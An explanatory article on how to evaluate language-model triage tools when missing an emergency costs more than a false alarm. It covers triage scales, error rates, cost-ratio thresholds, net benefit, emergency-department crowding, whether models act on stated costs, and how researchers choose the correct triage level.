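# Evaluating language model triage tools when missed emergencies cost more than false alarms

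## Triage, its two kinds of error, and the tools under test

Triage is the sorting of patients by how soon, and where, they need care. Emergency departments in the United States adopted it in the 1950s, and a nurse usually does it. More recently, people have begun asking language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, how soon and where to seek care, and hospitals have begun to try these programs at the triage desk. A triage tool can underestimate or overestimate how urgently a patient needs care, and underestimating is the more harmful error. Someone with a heart attack who stays at home may die, whereas an unnecessary hospital visit for a cold takes up an evening and staff time. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a triage tool's safety because it gives both errors the same weight.

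### Who goes first, and whether to go at all

Triage in an emergency department decides the order in which patients are treated. In *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review of the evidence behind such scales, Farrohknia, Castrén and colleagues (2011) point out that a department with no queue doesn't need triage. A low-priority patient waits longer but still expects to see a clinician, and a nurse can notice if the patient gets worse in the waiting room and raise the priority.

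Triage at home decides whether a person should seek care, what kind, and how soon. Unlike hospital triage, it doesn't order a queue, so it is needed even when the nearest hospital is empty. A patient told to stay at home may not be assessed again, because no nurse is there to see them deteriorate.

The most important scale for the hospital task is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of hospital resource the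 visit will take, which gives a level of 3, 4 or 5. The last question is whether the patient's vital signs call for a more urgent level. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider one.

| ESI level | What puts a patient there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction |
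| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Active chest pain that may be a heart attack, in a patient who is stable for the moment |
| 3 | Stable; two or more resources | A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen since early morning |
| 4 | Stable; one resource | A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat |
| 5 | Stable; no resources | A 42-year-old without symptoms who has lost an inhaler and wants a new prescription |

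A "resource" is a type of test or treatment. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource, a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two, and a prescription counts as none. Levels 3 to 5 are therefore forecasts of workload for patients the nurse already considers stable, and they depend partly on local habit. For example, in a hospital that does not routinely take throat cultures, the 19-year-old's sore throat becomes a level 5. Confusing levels 4 and 5 is therefore an error about how a hospital works, while giving a level-2 patient a 3 is a failure to detect danger. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales also have five levels, but unlike the ESI, they set a time limit for seeing a doctor at each level.

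For the home task, a useful scale is the four-level one that Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) used to test OpenAI's consumer health tool in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The patients below come from the case list in the paper's supplement.

- **A, stay at home and monitor:** a viral sore throat with mild fever.
- **B, see a doctor within weeks:** a growing mole.
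- **C, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours:** sudden weakness on one side of the face from Bell's palsy, a disorder of the facial nerve.
- **D, go to the emergency department now:** a stroke.

The last two patients may both first notice that half of their face has drooped, so a tool has to use the other details to tell C from D.

The two scales have no fixed conversion. A sore throat is an A on the home scale and usually a 4 on the ESI. Pain in the lower right abdomen, the classic sign of appendicitis, is an ESI 3, the middle level, but the physicians in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study accepted only C or D for it on the home scale. A tool that assigns ESI levels well may therefore still give people at home poor advice about whether to seek care.

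### Counting the errors

Undertriage means assigning a less urgent level than the reference standard, and overtriage means assigning a more urgent one. The reference standard is the label or outcome against which evaluators judge the decision. Undertriage is therefore impossible for patients whose correct level is the least urgent on the scale, and overtriage is impossible for those whose correct level is the most urgent.

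Interpreting either rate requires knowing which patients are in the denominator. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that assigned ESI levels to 10,030 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. The model undertriaged 13.1% of all visits and overtriaged 29.5%. Among visits with a reference level of 1, it undertriaged 67.1%. It assigned nearly all of those undertriaged patients to level 2, which still calls for rapid care, so the errors were less serious than the 67.1% rate suggests. But the overall rate does not show that undertriage was much more common among the sickest patients.

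The usual way to organise such counts is a two-by-two table, which needs a cut that turns the levels into a yes or a no. On the home scale the natural cut puts D on one side and A, B and C on the other. Suppose 100 people type their symptoms into a tool, and 10 of them have an emergency:

| | Emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advises the emergency department now | 8 | 18 | 26 |
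| Tool advises something less urgent | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Five rates follow from these invented numbers.

- **Prevalence** is the share of the group with an emergency: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of true emergencies that the tool identifies as emergencies: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-emergencies that it correctly keeps out of the emergency department: 72 of 90, also 80%.
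- **Positive predictive value** is the share of its emergency referrals that turn out to be right: 8 of 26, or 31%.
- **Negative predictive value** is the share of its less urgent advice that turns out to be right: 72 of 74, or 97%.

The two missed patients are 20% of the emergencies, 2% of all users and 2.7% of the people the tool steered away from the emergency department. All three percentages are correct, so a developer and a critic could each cite the one that suits them. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 80% here, but it would be 90% for a tool that never sent anyone to hospital.

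The predictive values also depend on prevalence. If half of the 100 people have an emergency and the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the positive predictive value rises from 31% to 80% and the negative predictive value falls from 97% to 80%.

Accuracy can also be misleading on real data. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, gave several models the transcripts of 1,057 triage conversations from three South Korean hospitals. They left out the two most urgent levels of the five-level Korean scale and asked the models to separate level 3, which they treated as urgent, from levels 4 and 5. Nurses had rated 761 of the patients (72%) as urgent. With a bare instruction and no worked examples, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best accuracy, 73.8%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 72.0%. But Flash's sensitivity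 was 67.9% and Pro's was 90.9%, so Flash missed about 244 urgent patients and Pro about 69. Pro's specificity was only 23.3%, and when it called a patient non-urgent it was wrong half the time. A rule calling every patient urgent would have matched its accuracy.

Newer models have since replaced both, but the same arithmetic applies. If one person in ten were urgent, Pro's sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 12%, down from 75% in the Korean sample, and a negative predictive value of about 96%, up from 50%. Predictive values from a hospital waiting room therefore do not transfer directly to the general public, even if the tool performs identically on each kind of patient.

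### Why the same words can get different answers

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the program on very large collections of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. The model usually picks fragments partly at random, so the same message can get different answers, and an early difference in wording can lead to a different triage level.

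A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the program's choice of each text fragment. At zero, the program always picks the most likely one, which in principle makes its answers repeatable. Lee and colleagues ran their models at zero for this reason, and their main comparison left out OpenAI's o3, whose temperature users could not change. The consumer version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested had no temperature setting, so members of the public could not adjust it either.

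Heerschap and colleagues measured the variation by running 40 written cases 20 times each under identical settings. On average, 85% of the runs on a case gave its most common ESI level. Agreement was higher, at 95%, for the advice addressed to the patient. They also tested a second version of the tool with explicit triage rules added. It gave each case the same ESI level on every run, but it undertriaged 29.8% of the 10,030 visits, compared with 13.1% for the version without the rules.

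### What the tools receive, and who reads the answer

Patient-facing tools advise the public directly, while clinician-facing tools suggest a triage level to a nurse or doctor, who decides. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review of 27 studies, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) similarly distinguish between systems that estimate risk in the emergency department and tools that mainly help people reach the right service from a distance.

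The two groups usually work from different information. Someone at home types an account of the symptoms and perhaps some medical history. A nurse has that account too, but can also see the patient and measure vital signs. The Emergency Nurses Association notes that appearance, effort of breathing, pulse and skin may be enough to identify a patient who needs immediate lifesaving care. Its handbook also describes an alert elderly patient who complains only of dizziness. If the patient's heart rate is 32 or 180, the patient is a level 1, however well they look. A chatbot would receive only the patient's age and the complaint of dizziness, without the heart rate.

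The patient's account still matters after vital signs have been measured. Farrohknia and colleagues stress that people with life-threatening conditions can have normal vital signs, and some drugs, such as beta blockers, keep the heart rate down in a seriously ill patient.

In practice, tools for staff and tools for consumers don't always differ in the information they receive. Lee and colleagues meant their models to support triage staff, but the models received a vital sign only if someone said it aloud. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote two versions of each case for the consumer tool, one with only symptoms and history and one that added vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. The additions raised accuracy on clear-cut cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, but not among the emergencies.

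The tool they tested, ChatGPT Health, is the most prominent patient-facing example. OpenAI announced it for a small group of early users on January 7 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Physicians had, however, helped to shape "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is effectively triage. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the wider release, which began on July 23 for adults in the United States, on the web and on iPhones, with free and paid plans. Users can now connect medical records and Apple Health data, although OpenAI warns that this information may be incomplete or out of date. More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions, including people who haven't connected their records.

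Health services are also introducing automated systems to handle patients' first contact. *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reported on December 3 that the institute was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina sites. In a pilot, the agent had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That figure measures workload, not safety, which depends on how many urgent callers reached a nurse late. In Britain, AI triage in the NHS App is still planned, with a target of April 2028 (Pkhakadze, 2026, *NHS Embraces Algorithmic Patient Routing*).

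ChatGPT for Healthcare, a language model product for clinicians, is a general assistant for clinical work, not a dedicated triage tool. OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* describes a November 2026 update that improved its clinical answers and added agents that operate other software. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues in which nurses with AI decision support more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

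Good results for AI triage do not necessarily apply to language models. Ashour and El-Banna's review covers work since 2010 on many kinds of machine-learning systems, including models that predict a single outcome such as hospital admission. Using assumed prevalences and thresholds, they project that AI-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. If the low ends of the two ranges correspond, and the high ends do too, that is between three and four extra false alarms for each additional critical illness caught.

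## What each error costs and where the threshold should sit

A triage tool can rarely determine with certainty whether a patient has an emergency, so someone has to decide when to send uncertain cases to hospital. That decision depends on how likely an emergency is and how much worse it is to miss one than to refer someone needlessly. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how to calculate this for medical treatment in the 1970s, and their method applies to triage with little change.

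### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a patient has an emergency, C_FN the cost of missing it (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Sending the patient to hospital is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Keeping the patient at home is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Hospital is therefore the better choice when

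p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for referral depends only on how many times worse a missed emergency is than a needless referral. If one missed emergency is as bad as R needless referrals, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). It is 50% when R is 1, 5% when R is 19, and 1% when R is 99. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 3% chance of an emergency can therefore give opposite advice if they use different values of R, without either making a medical error.

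In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added the option of finding out more before acting, which produces two thresholds. The physician withholds treatment below the "testing" threshold, treats at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and runs a test between the two. For a chatbot, the simplest test is another question. Someone with a headache may fall between the two thresholds until the tool asks whether the pain came on suddenly.

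### Net benefit

The same reasoning can score a whole tool. Vickers and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means odds of one to four. Net benefit uses those odds to put both kinds of error on one scale:

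Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of patients and p_t is the threshold probability. The last factor equals 1/R, so at a ratio of 19:1 one caught emergency offsets 19 needless referrals. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, usually next to the curves for treating everyone and treating no one. A tool is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is higher than that of both alternatives.

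Suppose 10,000 people consult a triage tool and 200 of them have an emergency. Tool A misses 10 emergencies and needlessly refers 2,940 people, while Tool B misses 40 and needlessly refers 490. Tool B's accuracy is 94.7%, compared with 70.5% for Tool A.

Choosing A over B means 30 fewer misses and 2,450 more needless referrals, so A is the better tool only if a miss is at least as bad as about 82 needless referrals. Sending everyone to hospital misses no emergencies but makes 9,800 needless referrals. That is 10 fewer misses than A and 6,860 more needless referrals, so it is better than A only if a miss is worse than 686 needless referrals. Keeping everyone at home is better than B only if a miss is less bad than about three needless referrals.

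The table gives the net benefit of each policy per 10,000 users. A value of 134 is as good as catching 134 emergencies with no needless referrals.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Everyone stays home | Tool B | Tool A | Everyone goes to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 0 | −330 | −2,750 | −9,600 |
| 19:1 | 5% | 0 | 134 | 35 | −316 |
| 99:1 | 1% | 0 | 155 | 160 | 101 |
| 999:1 | 0.1% | 0 | 160 | 187 | 190 |

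An approximate ratio can still be useful. Between 60:1 and 120:1, A and B differ by at most the equivalent of 11 missed emergencies per 10,000 users, so a hospital that is unsure where it falls in that range loses little by picking the wrong one. At 19:1, the difference is equivalent to 99 missed emergencies per 10,000 users.

The crossing point also depends on how common emergencies are. If 10% of users had an emergency and both tools kept the same sensitivity and specificity, A would catch 150 more emergencies than B but make 2,250 more needless referrals, so A would be better at any ratio above 15:1. People who agree on the ratio may therefore choose a cautious tool for a hospital waiting room but reject it for a consumer app.

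In the South Korean study by Lee and colleagues, where most patients were urgent, calling every patient urgent would have had a higher net benefit than either Gemini model if missing an urgent patient was judged more than about 1.1 times as bad as a false alarm.

### Where the ratio comes from

The cost ratio is partly a value judgement, so no measurement can settle it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent at midnight and a public insurer may reasonably want different ratios. A missed emergency harms the patient, while the bill and the longer queue from a needless referral fall largely on others.

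How much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm depends on the condition. Hospitals deliberately accept many false alarms in their protocols for stroke, sepsis and heart attack because delay does so much damage. A single ratio of the two harms for a general-purpose chatbot is an average over conditions that differ widely.

Researchers can try to elicit a ratio by asking people at what risk they would act, as in the prostate example. Emergency clinicians more often discuss an acceptable miss rate, where the miss rate is the share of patients sent home who later have a serious event. For chest pain, many accept no more than 0.1%, whereas the American College of Emergency Physicians recommends 1% to 2%. If those rates were decision thresholds, they would imply ratios of at least 999:1 and of 49:1 to 99:1. This conversion is rough because a miss rate is an average over everyone sent home.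 A patient at the threshold has a higher risk than that average, so the ratios clinicians actually apply are probably lower. Clinicians' answers may also reflect fear of being sued.

Developers often set limits on each error rate instead. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports no authoritative consensus on limits for remote advice to adults, and the system's developers chose their own. They set urgent undertriage at under 5%, a figure that draws partly on trauma guidance, and overtriage at under 30%. Such limits imply how much worse one error is than the other without stating it. If the first limit is a share of emergencies and the second a share of non-emergencies, tool A is right at both limits and tool B far exceeds the first. Yet B is the better choice whenever a missed emergency is between about 3 and 82 times as bad as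 a false alarm.

A more open approach is to name a range of ratios and show results across it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* does this for a model that classifies cell samples. The paper interprets the decision curve between thresholds of 5% and 30%, which correspond to treating a missed cancer as 19 times and about 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation. Readers who think a missed cancer is more than 19 times as bad can see that the analysis does not cover their view.

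### What a needless referral costs other patients

A needless referral takes up a patient's evening and some staff time, and it can also add to crowding in emergency departments, where long waits are associated with deaths. This makes it harder to defend treating a missed emergency as a very large number of times worse than a needless referral.

Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, analysed 5.2 million patients admitted through major emergency departments in England between April 2016 and March 2018. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and crowding, deaths within 30 days rose steadily with time in the department from the fifth hour to the twelfth. There was one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours. In *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful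 plan* (2026), the Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM), the professional body for British emergency doctors, used a similar rate to estimate 15,860 excess deaths in England in 2025. Both figures rely on observational data, and patients who wait longest may be sicker in ways that the adjustment misses.

It is less clear that needless referrals cause these waits. The patients in both estimates were waiting for a ward bed, which someone with a sore throat doesn't need. RCEM blames the overcrowding on hospitals' inability to move patients out of the department. *Association between boarding in the emergency department and in-hospital mortality*, a systematic review, also describes waits for ward beds as the most important cause of crowding, which doctors once blamed on unnecessary visits. Long waits can also delay later patients by keeping beds occupied for longer. In a study that Howlett,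 Cameron and Wood (2026) describe, every four hours spent waiting for a medical bed was associated with a further 8.6 hours on the ward.

The most direct evidence suggests that minor cases delay other patients only slightly. Schull and colleagues (2007), in *The effect of low-complexity patients on emergency department waiting times*, examined 4.1 million visits to 110 departments in Ontario. For every ten extra minor patients who arrived in an eight-hour period, the average stay of more complex patients rose by 5.4 minutes and their wait for a doctor by 2.1 minutes. An average department had about 17 of these more complex patients per period, so each extra minor visit added roughly nine minutes to their combined stay.

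That result may understate the harm from an overcautious chatbot. Schull and colleagues counted patients as low-complexity only if they walked in, received a low triage level and went home. Someone with chest pain whom a chatbot wrongly sends in is likely to need a heart tracing and blood tests, and may occupy a bay for hours. The data are also from 2002 and 2003.

Other research points to a much larger effect. The economist Lindsey Woodworth studied emergency departments that lost patients when a new one opened nearby. Volume fell by 10% on average and deaths within 30 days fell by 24%, according to *10% drop in ER volume significantly cuts patient death rates, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Eidstø, Ylä-Mattila and colleagues (2023) also link crowding to deaths among patients in Finland who were not critically ill, in *Emergency department crowding increases 10-day mortality for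 non-critical patients*.

These findings differ enough to change which tool is better. Suppose one missed emergency in ten leads to a death. Tool A's 30 fewer misses then save three lives, and its 2,450 extra referrals cancel that gain if about one in 800 causes a death elsewhere in the department. If the usual 30-day mortality were 1%, Woodworth's result would mean one death avoided for every 46 visits removed, and tool A's extra referrals would cause many more deaths than its fewer misses prevented. If the only harm is the few extra minutes found in the Ontario study, tool A is probably the better choice, because half of even the most complex patients there left within 4.7 hours, before Jones and colleagues found deaths rising.

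The Ontario figure is the better guide for sore throats and similar complaints. Woodworth's estimate covers far more than needless visits, because a new emergency department draws away patients of every severity, including many who would have needed a ward bed. But a ratio in the hundreds is hard to justify for a tool if the patients it wrongly flags often need tests or a bed, particularly in a hospital that is already full.

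### Errors of more than one level

The threshold formula is for yes-or-no decisions, but triage scales have three, four or five levels. On the home scale, telling a stroke patient to see a doctor within 48 hours and telling them to stay at home both count as missing an emergency. The two errors may be equally harmful in that case, because most of the damage from a stroke is done within hours and the appointment may come too late to help. But the appointment could save a patient whose infection is slowly getting worse.

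A safety score can hide missed emergencies, depending on which errors it counts. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) is a set of 200 written cases from Nigerian primary care with three urgency levels, the highest of which means referring the patient now. The first version's safety score counted a high-urgency case as safe unless the model put it in the lowest level, so a model that put all 100 of the most urgent patients in the middle level would have scored 100%.

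Counting large errors separately is an improvement. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) defines severe undertriage as rating a message two or more levels too low. Its four leading language model set-ups never did this on the test set, while conventional classifiers did it often. The smaller GPT-4o-mini scored below the leaders on average performance across the categories, but it had the lowest undertriage rate and recognised 98.4% of the messages that were urgent or higher.

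The number of levels a tool is off by is still only a rough guide to harm. A patient placed in ESI level 2 instead of level 1 should still get rapid care, but one placed in level 3 instead of level 2 may sit in the waiting room with a heart attack. The general solution is to give each possible error its own cost, based on the true level and the assigned level, then multiply each cost by the probability of that true level and assign the level with the lowest total. This takes 12 costs on a four-level scale, compared with two on a two-level scale. *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models* covers net benefit for outcomes with more than two categories, but someone still has to supply the costs.

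### When beds are scarce

The formula also assumes that each referral does the same harm however many others there are. This is reasonable for a tool with few users. But a tool that advises much of a city affects how full the hospital is, so each referral does more harm than the one before. The right threshold would be lower at four in the morning, when bays are empty, than on a busy Monday evening.

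The assumption fails more completely inside the department. Suppose one bay is free and five patients are waiting, with a 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 30% chance of needing immediate treatment. At a cost ratio of 99:1, all five are above the 1% threshold, so it doesn't help the nurse choose between them. The nurse has to rank them by how much each would lose by waiting. In effect, the threshold is the urgency of the least urgent patient who gets a bay, and it rises as the department fills.

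This is why calling all the South Korean patients urgent would be useless in practice, despite the high calculated net benefit. Overtriage at the triage desk can put a minor case ahead of a serious one, even though it brings no extra patients into the building. Woodworth and Holmes estimated the effect of these delays by comparing patients seen by stricter and more lenient triage nurses. An extra hour's wait raised the cost of care by about 30% for patients with the most acute conditions, and the effect fell to zero for less urgent patients. Cost is an indirect measure of harm, but the pattern supports judging tools for staff on how well they rank patients by urgency, as well as on how many they classify as urgent.

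### Whether language models act on stated costs

A hospital that has settled on a ratio could write it into the language model's instructions. This helps only if the model's answers then change in the right direction and by a sensible amount.

*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models with publicly available parameters: Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion and 32 billion). The study used the records of 768 women from a public diabetes dataset, each with up to eight facts such as age, blood glucose and body mass index. The models had to rate each woman's risk of developing diabetes in one word, HIGH or LOW.

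The researchers stated in the prompt how bad a missed case was relative to a false alarm, using 11 ratios from 1:20 to 20:1. They worded this statement in three ways. The original compared the cost of a "false negative" with that of a "false positive", the second compared missing a patient with flagging one unnecessarily, and the third called a missed diagnosis so many "fold more serious" than an unnecessary alert. A model that interprets the instruction correctly should respond the same way to all three.

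Liu and colleagues then looked at the probabilities the model gave to the words HIGH and LOW, which can shift even when the answer stays the same. Their mirror test makes two comparisons. Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 times that of a false alarm lowers the threshold given by the formula from 33% to about 5%, so the model should move towards HIGH. Raising the cost of a false alarm from 2 to 20 times that of a miss raises the threshold from 67% to about 95%, so the model should move towards LOW. A model passes if its probabilities shift in the right direction for most patients in both comparisons.

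The table shows the share of patients who did so. The first figure in each cell is for when misses are worse, and the second is for when false alarms are worse.

| Model | Original wording | Second wording | Third wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.9% / 78.6% | 62.4% / 48.7% | 19.8% / 97.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 94.4% / 85.8% | 74.1% / 22.1% | 0.3% / 37.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.7% / 6.4% | 93.6% / 15.1% | 77.9% / 17.8% |
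| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.9% / 10.7% | 78.8% / 40.8% | 7.6% / 96.5% |

The two larger models pass with the original wording, and the other 10 pairs of model and wording fail. In most of the failing pairs, the model's answers changed with the size of the number, regardless of which error it described. With the original wording, the smaller Qwen model moved towards HIGH by almost the same amount whichever error became more serious. With the third wording, the larger Qwen model moved towards LOW for nearly every patient when a missed diagnosis became more serious, which is the opposite of what the instruction implied. The result depends somewhat on which ratios are compared. With ratios of 10 and 2 instead of 20 and 2, the larger Llama model moved in the right directions on average under all three wordings.

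The coherence test checks whether the model's leaning for each patient rises or falls in the right order across all five ratios on each side. The same two pairs passed, with 84.8% of patients in order on both sides for Qwen and 77.7% for Llama. In the other ten pairs, the share ranged from 0.1% to 37.8%.

The models had the necessary information. From their internal activity, the researchers could separate women who developed diabetes from those who did not about as well as standard statistical methods can. They could also tell which error was worse according to the prompt, though this is partly trivial because the two kinds of prompt contain different text. Together, the results suggest that the models' difficulty was in combining risk with the severity of each error to make a decision.

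With no stated error costs, all four models leaned towards HIGH to varying degrees. Qwen 7B flagged 98% of the women who developed diabetes and 72% of those who did not, while Llama 8B flagged 88% and 51%. If a buyer doesn't specify a cost ratio, the operating point therefore depends on the model.

These results don't transfer directly to current triage tools. Predicting diabetes over five years is a different task from recognising an emergency, and the four models date from 2024 and are small by today's standards. They also had to answer in one word, without working through the problem first. Neither test measured whether the shifts were large enough, so they may have been too small even in the two successes.

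Newer models do better on actual triage cases. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues tested six models on 1,248 versions of the written cases from the ChatGPT Health study. They ran the models at three levels of reasoning, the text a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. They asked for the probability of an emergency in one conversation and a triage decision in another, then calculated which cost ratio best explained the decisions. They repeated this with seven stated ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1.

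GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering closely followed the ratio stated in the prompt over most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models without reasoning hardly changed their decisions when the ratio changed. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always adjusted in the right direction, but by too little, especially at extreme ratios. When the prompt gave no ratio, the models' decisions implied a moderate to strong preference for avoiding misses, and that preference changed with the reasoning setting. A hospital that changes the setting to save money may therefore change its triage policy without noticing.

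Small models can learn the rule, which matters to hospitals that keep patient data on their own computers. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models on yes-or-no decisions from 20 datasets. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same response. Mentioning costs also changed their probability estimates by 16 to 24 percentage points more than chance variation would explain, although the evidence about the case was identical. After further training on worked examples, Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording, but they did less well when the costs were described in an unfamiliar form.

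A hospital can also ask the model only for a probability and let ordinary software apply the threshold. This is difficult if the model is poorly calibrated, for example if emergencies don't occur in 5% of the cases to which it gives a 5% chance. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues found most of the models poorly calibrated, so a 19:1 ratio does not translate into a cut-off of 5% on the model's own scale. They suggest that clinicians review a modest sample of local cases, choose a ratio, and find the cut-off that gives the lowest total of errors on that sample, weighted by that ratio. The method works as long as the model ranks patients well and its errors stay the same, so the hospital would have to repeat it from time to time.

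## What counts as the correct triage level

An evaluator must decide which patients had an emergency before calculating a tool's sensitivity or undertriage rate, but no test measures urgency directly. Urgency is how much worse a patient would do by waiting, and nobody can observe the same patient both waiting and not waiting. Researchers therefore choose something they can observe as a stand-in for urgency and treat it as the right answer. *Challenges in the validation of triage systems at emergency departments* (Moll, 2010) describes this choice as the first step in validating a triage system. Choosing a different stand-in can greatly change the same tool's results.

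### Seven stand-ins and how they mislead

As a stand-in for the correct level, evaluators can most easily obtain the one that a nurse or doctor recorded at the time, but these records include clinicians' mistakes. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, found that nurses had given ESI level 4 to some patients with acute strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs. An evaluator who treated the nurses' levels as correct would count a tool's choice of level 2 for those patients as overtriage.

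The members of an expert panel rate each case separately, then settle on one level by vote, median or discussion. Panels can get cases wrong. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a case about a person with unequal pupils after a head injury. The median rating from a panel of emergency physicians was to stay at home, but another emergency physician who read the same text was worried about a bleed and chose the emergency department.

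Clinical guidelines assign a level by rule, which reduces differences between raters but doesn't remove mistakes in the rule itself. The Manchester Triage System, for example, is a set of 52 flowcharts for complaints such as headache or shortness of breath. In *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (2017), Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues compared the levels nurses reached with what later happened to patients, and found that the chest pain flowchart had a sensitivity below 50%. A tool that matched the flowchart's results perfectly would miss the same patients.

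Other stand-ins are later events such as hospital admission, intensive care and death. These are easy to find in records, but they can miss an emergency that staff treated successfully. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* gives the example of anaphylactic shock. If triage fails to recognise the shock but timely treatment still prevents death and intensive care, a study based on those outcomes won't count the error. Admission can also overstate urgency, because a frail patient with nobody at home may need a bed without needing it quickly.

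The need for a life-saving intervention, such as mechanical ventilation, is closer to what triage is supposed to detect, but it may arise after triage. For example, a patient who takes insulin and then waits for hours without eating may need concentrated glucose for low blood sugar that no nurse could have found when the patient arrived.

Resource use, which separates ESI levels 3 to 5, depends on the doctor as well as the patient. According to research that Sax and colleagues cite, emergency physicians vary twofold in the resources they use and in their decisions to admit. Counting resources can also make a nurse's justified caution look like a mistake. If a patient with a sudden severe headache has only one test, a scan that comes back clear, they have used one resource, which corresponds to level 4, even though the nurse was right to suspect a bleed.

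A composite combines several of these items because any one of them can miss some emergencies. It depends on hospitals recording all of them. If a hospital doesn't record emergency surgery, a patient who needed it may look no more urgent than one admitted for a routine course of antibiotics.

Studies most often use hospital admission as a stand-in for the correct triage level. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 66 studies, most of which used several stand-ins. Of these studies, 47 used admission, 27 length of stay, 14 resource use, 13 intensive care, 12 death in the department, 9 expert opinion and 8 costs. The reviewers did not compare studies on length of stay or cost, because both depend heavily on how a department is run. Expert opinion is rare in this count partly because the review excluded studies based on written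 cases. In an earlier review cited by Sax and colleagues, more than three-quarters of studies relied on expert opinion.

### The Manchester composite

The 2017 Manchester study used one of the most carefully designed composites. Zachariasse and colleagues asked a neurologist, a trauma surgeon, an intensive care specialist, a cardiologist, an emergency physician and a paediatrician to choose the items. They then applied the result to 288,663 visits at two Dutch hospitals and one Portuguese hospital. These are the criteria for adults:

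| Category | Longest acceptable wait | What puts a patient there |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 10 minutes | Very abnormal vital signs; unconscious or responding only to pain; death in the department; admission to intensive or high care; emergency surgery within four hours |
| R2 | 60 minutes | Drugs or fluids through a drip, or a nebuliser, in the department; any other hospital admission |
| R3 | 2 to 4 hours | None of the above |

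Having three categories avoids the assumption that every patient with a bad outcome belonged in the top triage level. *Development of outcomes for evaluating emergency care triage* criticises earlier research for making this assumption.

The researchers treated unmeasured vital signs as normal. This is reasonable for most patients, since nurses tend to skip measurements in people who look well. Staff recorded a heart rate for 74% of R1 patients but only 36% of R3 patients. However, a patient with an undetected fast pulse would end up in R3, and a nurse who had sensed that something was wrong would appear to have overtriaged them.

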